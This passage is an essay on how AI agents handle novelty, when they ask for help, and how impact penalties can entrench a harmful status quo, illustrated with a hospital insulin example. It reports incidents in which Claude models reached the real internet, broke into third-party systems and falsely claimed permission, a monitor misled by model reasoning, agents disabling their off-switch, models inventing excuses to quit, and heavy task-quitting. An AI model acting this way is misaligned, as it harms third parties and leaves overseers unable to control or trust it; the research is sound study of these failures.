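P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent never observes the probabilities given by μ, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

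The agent can reuse old answers because of an assumption called local generalisation, which is that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a fixed number. Suppose the pharmacist chose an order in a week when patients used 480 vials, and this week they used 490. If L is 0.0001 per vial, reusing the old order adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

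This assumption isn't enough by itself. An agent might face a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one kind gives no information about the rest. If the agent asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. In the three researchers' construction, with L set to 1, each wrong choice carries an average 0.0025 per cent risk of disaster. The agent then has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding disaster, although the mentor would never have caused one. The researchers proved that every agent whose rate of asking falls to zero faces this problem in the worst case.

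They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples. A pharmacist who follows a few fixed thresholds would qualify, as long as nobody picks the situations to trip the agent up. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives less weight to candidates that would have answered differently. This limits how often it chooses wrongly. Before acting, the agent also finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, which limits the harm from each wrong choice. An order for 900 vials is therefore unfamiliar until the pharmacist has chosen 900 in similar circumstances, no matter how many orders for 500 are on record.

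*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn high rewards, in worlds where one choice can determine everything that follows. It compares the agent's performance over its whole run with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point. If an agent enters a trap on the first day, every day it spends there therefore counts against it, whereas many earlier guarantees would not have counted those days.

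Both the total shortfall in reward and the expected number of questions grow no faster than about

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, which could make the figures much higher, this gives the following limits on the share of decisions that need a question.

| Measurements (n) | After 26,000 decisions | After a million decisions | Growth in decisions needed to halve the share |
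|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 16 times |
| 5 | 43% | 32% | About 4,100 times |
| 20 | 79% | 72% | About 4 trillion times |

An agent that tracked 20 measurements could thus ask about most of its decisions for as long as it is in use without exceeding the limit. The rate is slow because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask questions in every region of a large space. Plaut and colleagues expect that existing records would help greatly, and a hospital pharmacy has years of them.

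The proof also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which no novelty detector can do. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray is usually about as worrying as a 3.1 mm one. But if the danger rises sharply between those two sizes, a detector that records only size will treat two very different cases as alike, and the agent won't ask for help.

### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be unavailable to help, either because they are asleep or because they are responsible for a thousand agents. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that has nobody to ask. It can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar conditions. The policy's reward is at most 1 but could be negative without limit, and it changes by at most L for each unit of distance from familiar conditions.

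Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in familiar conditions and L is 0.1. At a distance of 3 the agent can't earn less than 0.2, so it should go ahead. At a distance of 20 it could lose 1.5. Liaw and Plaut's agent accepts limited losses of this kind within a trusted region and abstains outside it. Within the region, it also stops acting wherever its results have already shown that the policy does harm. If situations keep arising from the same fixed source, its average loss compared with always making the right choice falls towards zero, although again the guarantee is weak when there are many measurements.

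Caution stops working if every situation is far from any familiar one. The policy might then earn a reward of 1 every time or cause a huge loss, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. If it never acts, it gives up all the rewards in the first case, but if it tries the policy even once, it may suffer the huge loss in the second. Liaw and Plaut proved that no rule does well in both cases.

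Their model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That may be true for a surgical robot that hasn't made the first cut, but not for the medicine agent, because the insulin runs out if it stops ordering. The agent could get closer to a safe option by ordering the usual 500 vials immediately and asking only about the other 400.

### Letting language models quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would stop when they should. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks, with another model simulating the tools. The requests were innocent but left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give "Alice Smith" delivery access to a house without saying which Alice Smith.

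Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, another allowed it, and the strictest required it in certain situations, including when the model "cannot rule out negative consequences for any of the possible actions". Taken literally, that last condition is close to strong precaution and would stop almost any task.

The models didn't take it literally. On average, the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but the models differed widely.

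| Model | Safety, without and with strict instructions | Helpfulness, without and with | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Merely allowing the models to quit raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the models had a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions could overcome.

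Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks, yet remained almost as helpful as before. According to the researchers, it mostly quit tasks it would have handled badly anyway. Its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so it could not fall much. GPT-5 was nearly as safe and much more helpful, while quitting a sixth as often as Claude. This is a better result, and it suggests that a capable agent can often finish a task safely instead of quitting.

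The study provides little evidence about needless refusal, because every task contained a hidden danger or ambiguity and the simulator was set up to cause problems. A hospital would also want to know how many of its ordinary orders the same instructions would stop.

Evidence from training shows that an agent can stop to avoid hard work as well as danger. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in the training of Claude Mythos 5, meaning cases where the model recognised a rule and argued its way round it. Its classifiers flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes. In 18.6 per cent of those, or well under 1 per cent of all episodes, the model had invented an excuse to give up.

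### Knowing when to ask

Quitting ends the task, while a question may rescue it. In principle the agent should ask whenever

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

If a wrong insulin order costs the hospital 500 and the pharmacist's time costs 5, the agent should ask the pharmacist once the chance of a mistake passes 1 per cent. Novelty matters here only because it raises that chance.

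Language models are poor at judging when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave leading models database and programming tasks with essential details missing, and a tool for asking a person. The models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 64 to 88 per cent of the programming tasks within three attempts if they had all the details from the start. When they had to decide what to ask, the best model solved 38 per cent of the database tasks and 12 per cent of the programming tasks.

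The benchmark also scores the questions, giving a high score only if a model asks about most of the real gaps and wastes few questions on anything else. The average was about 40 per cent. OpenAI's GPT models rarely asked and went straight to work. In programming, where the models have a lot of general experience, they tended to fill the gaps with confident guesses based on common practice. Their familiarity with programming in general had hidden the fact that the particular task was new. But the researchers found that training could improve the score.

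How readily a model asks for help is also hard to predict. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how readily models hand a decision to a person, and found that the implied threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and the larger GPT-5-mini. Models also misjudged their own accuracy, sometimes in opposite directions for a small and a larger model from the same family. A hospital that upgraded its agent could find that the new version asked far more or far fewer questions under the same instructions.

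The opposite failure is to ask about everything. In *How²* (2025), an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B had to work out how to make objects in a test based on *Minecraft*. It succeeded on about 20 per cent of tasks alone. With a teacher it succeeded on 50 to 59 per cent, but it asked for help on more than 90 per cent. This version of the agent kept no record of the answers, so it couldn't become less reliant on the teacher. Help was generally most useful before the agent had taken any action.

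Saved answers also have limits, because the environment can change after training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for this harder case, in which an agent trains without an expert and must then decide when to hand over control to one in a changed environment.

### Explaining the surprise away

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 show what can happen when an agent notices something strange and carries on. Testers had wrongly told the Claude models that they had no internet access. A rule to stop when surprised would have worked better in some of the incidents than in others.

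Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and interpreted signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. Investigators later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore detect the surprise, but its earlier reasoning and commitment to the task interfered.

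So a rule requiring the model to stop whenever it was surprised would probably have failed, because the model would have decided it wasn't surprised. A separate program that compared the testers' description with the facts could have stopped the run at the first outside connection. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

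The timing of an instruction also matters. The investigators replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction given at the start of a long job may therefore have little effect by the time the agent needs it.

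In another incident, an internal research model lost its intended target when the test equipment shut down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company. When the investigators replayed that last moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. They also replayed earlier moments with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from the discovery that the target was gone, it quit within four turns every time, but starting from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. The replays start from edited records, so the exact rates may not carry over to new situations, but the results are still a good reason to let agents end a task without penalty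 at the first sign of trouble.

Agents also need a working way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target, realised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented this. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for a solution and broke into a third party's system.

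Surprise would have been the wrong trigger for Claude Opus 4.7 to stop or ask for help. It recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When the investigators asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, but when they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. A pause would have helped only if it had led the model to ask who had given permission.

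A general ban on novelty would have prevented all four incidents, but it would also have ended the exercises almost at once, because the models' job was to find weaknesses nobody had shown them. It would be better for agents to stop or ask for help when what they find conflicts with what people told them about their situation. For example, an agent told that it has no internet access would stop or ask if it reached the internet, but it could continue after finding a new solution inside the permitted system.

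The pressure to ask less can come from users. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on deliberately impossible tasks, where the model earned reward only by accepting failure. For a second version, Anthropic removed these tasks, which it suspected of making the model lazy, and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the impossible tasks a mistake.

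### What developers write for their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. One reason is that Claude will meet situations no rule anticipated, and Anthropic wants it to find the best action in them. This is nearly the opposite of treating novelty as a hazard, since a new situation becomes a reason to think harder.

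Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, so it sees the strongest case for firm rules where mistakes would do severe harm, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Many irreversible steps would meet the first condition, whether new or routine. The 2026 incidents arguably met the first two, which supports a firm rule against touching systems not named in the task.

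OpenAI has given more weight to who has the right to decide. In a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, it wrote that models should follow a chain of command from the company through developers to users. The Spec's preamble, which stated the company's broad aims, could help when it was unclear how the rules applied. But OpenAI didn't want a model to try to benefit humanity on its own initiative, so a model that thought of an unconventional step for the public good would still need authority to take it.

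Both approaches depend on a model noticing when its rules or instructions don't settle what to do. HiL-Bench found that models are very weak at a similar skill.

### The people who answer

Answering an agent's questions takes people's time. If the medicine agent asked about 8 per cent of its 26,000 yearly decisions and each answer took three minutes, the pharmacist would spend about 100 hours a year on them. If it asked about 79 per cent, the pharmacist would spend about 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job. An urgent order might also miss the day's last delivery while the agent waited for an answer.

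More questions can make the hospital less safe, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Suppose 20 of the agent's orders each year are dangerous. If the agent asks 20,000 questions, including one about each dangerous order, a tired pharmacist spots 30 per cent of the 20, or six. If it asks only 2,000 questions and covers 15 of the dangerous orders, an alert pharmacist spots 90 per cent of those, or 13 or 14. These figures are invented, but asking more questions lets more dangerous orders through whenever the loss of attention outweighs the extra coverage.

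Approval by habit also teaches the agent the wrong lesson. Once the pharmacist has approved a dangerous order out of habit, the agent will treat similar orders as familiar and stop asking about them. The mathematical models avoid this because the mentor shows what they would do without ever seeing a proposal from the agent. A hospital could do the same for its riskiest drugs by asking the pharmacist to write an order before seeing the agent's.

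The agent's account of the situation can mislead a reviewer too. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A pharmacist who reads only the agent's explanation of why 900 vials is a routine order could be misled in the same way, so the question should include the stock figures and the order history.

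Sometimes the situation is as new to the helper as to the agent. The proofs show only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so they offer little assurance of safety if the mentor is likely to cause a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent at all. That advice doesn't help a hospital that is already using an agent when its ordering network fails for the first time.

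The pharmacist may know no more than the agent about how long the network will be down or whether a foreign supplier is reliable. But the pharmacist can phone the other hospital, has the authority to borrow its insulin, and can decide which patients should come first if there isn't enough. The agent's instructions may not cover that last decision.

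## How aversion to novelty can protect a harmful status quo

Suppose a hospital's pharmacy has always filled insulin orders first come, first served, even during shortages. The ward for elderly patients has too few nurses and sends its orders last, so its patients have gone short for years, though nobody planned it. A rule against novelty gives the medicine agent no reason to object to this practice, but it does give the agent a reason to object to sharing the insulin by medical need, because that would be new.

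Sunstein argued that people overlook the harms of the status quo because their attention is selective. An agent's design can make it overlook them too, if it measures its effects against the world as it is, copies what people have done before, or favours doing nothing.

### Change compared with what?

Some agents pay a penalty for changing the world, whether or not the change is new. The effect is often similar, since a big change usually leads somewhere unfamiliar. But this kind of penalty, called an impact penalty, needs a baseline to measure the change from. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the agent's reward as:

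reward = task reward − λ × d(present state, baseline)

Here d is the distance between the two states, and λ sets how much that distance costs.

Researchers have mostly used three baselines. Say the pharmacy had 1,000 vials of insulin on Monday. Patients have since used 300, and the agent added 400 on Tuesday and 100 today, so there are now 1,200. The starting-state baseline is Monday's 1,000 vials. The inaction baseline is the 700 that would be left if the agent had never ordered any. The stepwise inaction baseline is the 1,100 there would be if the agent had skipped only today's order.

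Designers also have to choose how to measure distance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the possibilities that the agent has closed off. A state that takes N steps to reach has a reachability of γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1, and a state that the agent can't reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is then:

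d = the average, over all states s, of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the present state, 0)

Suppose breaking a vase puts 40 of 100 possible states out of reach, each of which was ten steps away. If γ is 0.99, each had a reachability of about 0.90, so the distance is 0.4 × 0.90, or 0.36.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. Their agent keeps track of how well it could pursue various other goals, and pays whenever an action changes that:

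reward = R(s, a) − λ × (the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|)/(the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

R is the task reward, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in one test five of them were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would be permanently stuck.

This formula penalises improvements as well as losses. If an action raises the agent's prospects on one goal from 10 to 12 and lowers them on another from 10 to 9, the improvement accounts for two-thirds of the penalty. Turner and colleagues penalised both because an agent that expects people to switch it off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In their tests, the agent penalised only for losses did disable the switch.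 But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every difference can also keep the agent from making desirable changes.

### Blocking other people and undoing good work

These early papers tested the penalties in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a certain square. With no penalty, Krakovna and colleagues' agent usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 out of an ideal 1. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two distance measures, it scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent kept it from the customer. In a similar test, Turner and colleagues' agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person.

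A hospital agent with this baseline could have a reason to stop a nurse from using the last dose of an antidote, because using it would empty a shelf that was full when the agent started. It could also have a reason to block staff trying to reform the insulin rule.

The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent was there. But it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

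An agent could also harm a patient whom the pharmacy had mistakenly left off its insulin list. If the agent got a single reward for finding the mistake but a penalty for every week the patient received insulin, it could increase its total reward by taking the patient off the list again once the mistake had been corrected.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing more. But the agent's mistakes also become part of the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default,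 so the agent has no further reason to prevent it.

For this reason, the 2020 paper returned to the ordinary inaction baseline. It handles the rescued vase by having designers reward the agent in every state where the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that researchers still need a baseline that lets an agent repair the damage it causes without undoing what it has achieved.

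### When the default does harm

None of these baselines requires the default to be good. The 2020 agent earns extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, such as putting flowers in the vase. By itself this would give it a reason to take food from people, since nobody can do anything with food that someone has eaten. The researchers therefore limited the credit for each future task. In a world without chance, the credit is:

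credit = the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ

Here n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's current state, and m is the number it would take if the agent had followed the default. If the default makes a task impossible, γᵐ is 0, so the agent gets no credit for keeping that task possible. In the sushi test, the agent took the dish in every run without this limit and never with it.

But the limit works the same way when the default is harmful. If the usual rule leaves the elderly patients with no insulin, treating them later is impossible by default, so the agent gets no credit for saving their share. The researchers proved that, in a world without chance, an agent with no other task can't do better than follow the default. This protects the hungry customer from interference, but it also means the agent gains nothing by helping the elderly patients.

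Krakovna and colleagues chose this deliberately. They define interference as departing from the default for any purpose other than the current task. They accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but argue that the agent doesn't cause them, so "they don't count as side effects of the agent's actions". This is a reasonable limit on a machine whose judgment nobody trusts yet. The argument is less convincing for the medicine agent, which would itself carry out the unfair rule by filling the orders.

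A bad default can also hide new harm. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if every ward would run out of insulin without the medicine agent, a penalty that counts only losses would not apply to a plan that supplied all the wards but one.

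According to Lindner and colleagues, impact penalties assume that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. They describe an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. The agent should remove it, but an impact penalty would discourage this. They also imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so its agent prefers a small amount of poison to a larger amount of oxygen. To fix this, a designer has to specify which changes are good, which is the problem impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

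Later researchers have made progress on some of these problems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that attainable utility preservation also worked in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only effects the agent expects to be negative. However, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still work only in fairly simple settings, because they require the agent to observe the state of its world.

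Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid that requirement by using other programs to score each action. They apply this method to language models that write code. It penalizes an action by the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as handing over to a person. The penalty becomes stricter after harmful results and looser after safe ones. But it counts differences in both directions, so an action that every scorer rates far above the default is penalized too.

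These measures also give little guidance on whose options matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. An insulin rule could leave a patient with no options without limiting the agent's. The paper instead proposes first requiring that an action be acceptable for the people it affects, then letting the agent pursue its own goal within that limit.

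Another approach tests whether an agent will avoid a particular harm, without measuring how far it departs from any baseline. *HarvestBench* (2026) shows language models an animal in their path and what they must give up to spare it, then records whether they do. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A model that weighs harms directly may still value some victims more than others, perhaps in ways it learned from people.

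### A thousand precedents

An agent with no impact penalty can still preserve a bad practice if it treats precedent as a sign of safety. The Golden Handcuffs agent shows how this works, because its safety guarantee weakens as an event recurs. If the agent causes event E for the nth time, then:

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

As before, −L is the lowest reward the agent believes possible, K(E) is the number of bits needed to recognise E, and C is a constant. The left side grows with each occurrence of E, so L has to be larger to guarantee that the agent won't cause the next one.

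| Occurrence that the agent must not cause | L required, compared with the first occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 10th | About 120 times as large |
| 100th | About 4,400 times as large |
| 1,000th | About 99,000 times as large |
| 10,000th | About 1.8 million times as large |

Suppose the pharmacy has used its unfair insulin rule 1,000 times, and a fairer rule would take as many bits to recognise. L would need to be about 100,000 times larger to guarantee that the agent didn't use the unfair rule again than to stop it from being the first to use the fair one. The same would be true of a bank's agent if the bank had refused loans to people from one district for decades.

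The formula shows only what the agent may do. The agent will follow the unfair rule if it expects a high reward from doing so, and the medicine agent probably would. Its reward depends on total sales and total unmet demand, so a shortage lowers that reward by the same amount whichever ward goes without.

A pharmacist can start a reform by using the fair rule first, but the agent may be slow to follow. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors would have to set the 36 precedents calculated earlier before the agent could use the fair rule. With one shortage a week, this would take more than eight months.

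Adding more mentors can make it easier for a bad practice to get through, because Ebtekar and Cohen promise only that the agent will avoid what all of its mentors avoid. If nine pharmacists share insulin by need and a tenth fills orders as they arrive, the tenth can set a precedent for the agent. One fair-minded pharmacist can likewise set a precedent for sharing by need. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, as measured by reward. If the reward counted how evenly the wards shared the shortages, the agent would tend to learn from the fairer pharmacists, so the reward function matters at least as much as the choice of mentors.

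Abolishing the old rule could also help. The old rule has 1,000 precedents, but the event "somebody used the old rule after the ban" has never happened. A program needs only a few more bits to recognise this event, so with a large enough L, the agent can't revive the old rule until a mentor does. This works only if the ban appears clearly in the agent's records, so an announcement at a staff meeting that the agent never hears about isn't enough.

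### Language models that favour inaction

Language models learn from examples and people's ratings instead of a formula like this, but some have shown a bias towards leaving things alone. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's method.

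In the first of four studies, 285 Americans and the four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to advise doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. This was true whether or not the action broke a moral rule. For example, the models were more likely to advise keeping a law as it was when a controversial change would have improved public health.

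The models also tended to answer "no", which can look like a preference for inaction. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

Asking each question both ways separates a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering no. Suppose, for illustration, that a model says no 90 per cent of the time when asked whether to leave to help, and 50 per cent of the time when asked whether to stay. It favours helping in 10 per cent of its answers to the first question and 50 per cent to the second, an average of 30 per cent. If people favour helping half the time under either wording, the model leans 20 percentage points further towards inaction than they do, and its advice changes by 40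 points with the wording. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in real models. The biases persisted in a second study of 474 people, which used reworded dilemmas, and in a third, which used everyday problems from an internet forum. People's answers were much more stable.

The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, nor did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what its developers and users considered good behaviour. One possible reason is that people blame a chatbot more readily for harm from bold advice than for harm from advice to wait.

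These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Answers to moral questions can also depend on trivial details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgment, and concluded that some earlier findings did not hold up. Cheung and colleagues' rewording guards against part of this problem. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. In the tests of whether agents would quit, described earlier, language models had a "compulsion to act". A model could therefore advise a pharmacist to leave the insulin rule alone, yet apply the rule without hesitation when asked to fill the orders.

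### How opinions can lock in

An AI system can also make people more attached to what they already believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people who learn from an AI system that is learning from them. Lock-in here means that a belief has become irreversibly entrenched. The researchers found that the outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N is the number of agents in the group, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. They ran 15 simulations at each of several values. When the result was 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every group settled on something false. At exactly 1, beliefs still tended towards the truth, but the groups became too confident.

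Echoes give a rough idea of why. If each echo is 0.9 times as strong as the last, the original sound and its echoes add up to ten times the original. If each echo is at least as strong as the last, the total grows without limit. Similarly, an opinion that returns from a trusted AI can seem like new evidence, although it is partly the group's own opinion coming back. In a group of 101, trust levels of only 0.1 each way are enough to reach the threshold of 1.

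In the pharmacy, the agent might learn what a normal insulin order looks like from the pharmacists, while new pharmacists learn it from the agent. Each would then seem to confirm the other's figure, even if nobody had checked it against patients' needs for years. An agent that also distrusted unusual orders would make a mistake in that figure harder to discover. The model uses only simulated beliefs and fixed levels of trust, whereas real pharmacists can stop trusting the agent once patients fall ill, so it shows how lock-in could happen but not how often it does.

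### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed two ways to detect status quo bias, a bias towards existing arrangements. One of them, the reversal test, applies when somebody thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity. They should then ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think so, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

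A hospital board could test whether a novelty penalty distorts its medicine agent's choices. Suppose the hospital keeps a reserve of 1,000 vials, worth 100 a month to patients before any penalty, while 1,200 vials would be worth 115 and 800 would be worth 80. An agent that subtracts 40 for novelty values the larger reserve at 75 and the smaller one at 40, so it rejects both, though without the penalty it would choose 1,200. The board could confirm the penalty's effect with a simulation in which the hospital has always kept 1,200 vials. The agent would then value 1,200 at 115 and a cut to 1,000 at 60, so it would keep the larger reserve.

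Someone might reply that any change has costs, so moving in either direction could be worse than staying put. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test addresses some of these cases. Their example is a chemical in the water supply that threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, but the test also applies to insulin. Suppose a faulty fridge starts to spoil vials, so the reserve will fall from 1,000 to 800 unless the hospital raises its standing order. Most people would raise it. Later an engineer repairs the fridge, and the reserve will climb to 1,200 unless the hospital lowers the order again. If lowering it would be a mistake, then 1,200 vials are probably better than 1,000, and there was a strong case for the larger reserve even before the fridge failed.

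The test works because "status quo" can mean the present level or the present course of events. When the fridge fails, the hospital has to act to keep the reserve at 1,000 vials, but if it leaves the order unchanged after the repair, the reserve rises to 1,200. Impact penalties have the same ambiguity. An agent with a starting-state baseline of 1,000 vials has a reason to raise the order when the fridge fails and lower it after the repair, while an agent with an inaction baseline has no such reason to change the order. Neither penalty depends on how much insulin the patients need.

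### Reasons to leave things alone

A defender of existing practice can pass the reversal test by giving a good reason to keep it, such as the cost of changing. Suppose the fair insulin rule would be worth 10 a month more than the old one, but retraining staff and correcting early mistakes would cost 60. The change would pay for itself after six months, so it isn't worthwhile if the pharmacy will close in five. But the hospital would pay this cost only once. An agent that deducts 40 every month because a rule is new would never adopt the fair one, however long the hospital expected to use it.

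Conservative thinkers such as Edmund Burke have also argued that old practices contain knowledge that nobody has written down. The insulin rule may have an advantage that a reformer would miss, which is that a queue is hard to cheat. If the pharmacy shared insulin by need instead, every ward would have a reason to exaggerate its needs. An agent that dropped the old rule because it looked unfair might soon send the most insulin to the wards that exaggerated most.

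G. K. Chesterton made a similar point with the story of a reformer who wants to remove a fence because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer says he may be allowed to remove it once he finds out what it is for. This is good advice, but it treats novelty only as evidence of a possible hazard, since the objection can disappear once somebody understands the fence. If the queue's purpose is to prevent exaggeration, the pharmacy could keep the queue and set aside a minimum amount for the elderly ward.

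How much we can learn from an old practice's survival also depends on who could have changed it. If every ward suffered equally from the insulin rule and could complain, its survival would be decent evidence that it worked. But patients on the elderly ward may not know why their insulin is late, and the wards that order early have no reason to object. The rule's survival may then show only that it suits the people whose complaints the pharmacy hears. To check this without changing anyone's treatment, the agent could count how often each ward has gone short and give the figures to the pharmacist.

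## What happened when regulators treated new things more strictly than old

Governments have spent decades applying stricter rules to new products than to old ones, and economists have measured some of the results. There is no similar record for AI agents in hospitals, because no hospital has run a novelty-averse agent long enough to show which old practices it would preserve.

### Screening the new, tolerating the old

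Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, described this pattern in a law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", and in a shorter companion piece, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). The companion piece distinguishes two ways of handling danger. Under standard setting, which Congress mostly uses for old risks, a firm carries on as usual until an agency has evidence of harm and orders a change. Under screening, which Congress mostly uses for new risks, a firm needs permission first. American agencies therefore set standards for cars, coal plants and old chemicals, but screen aircraft, nuclear plants and new chemicals.

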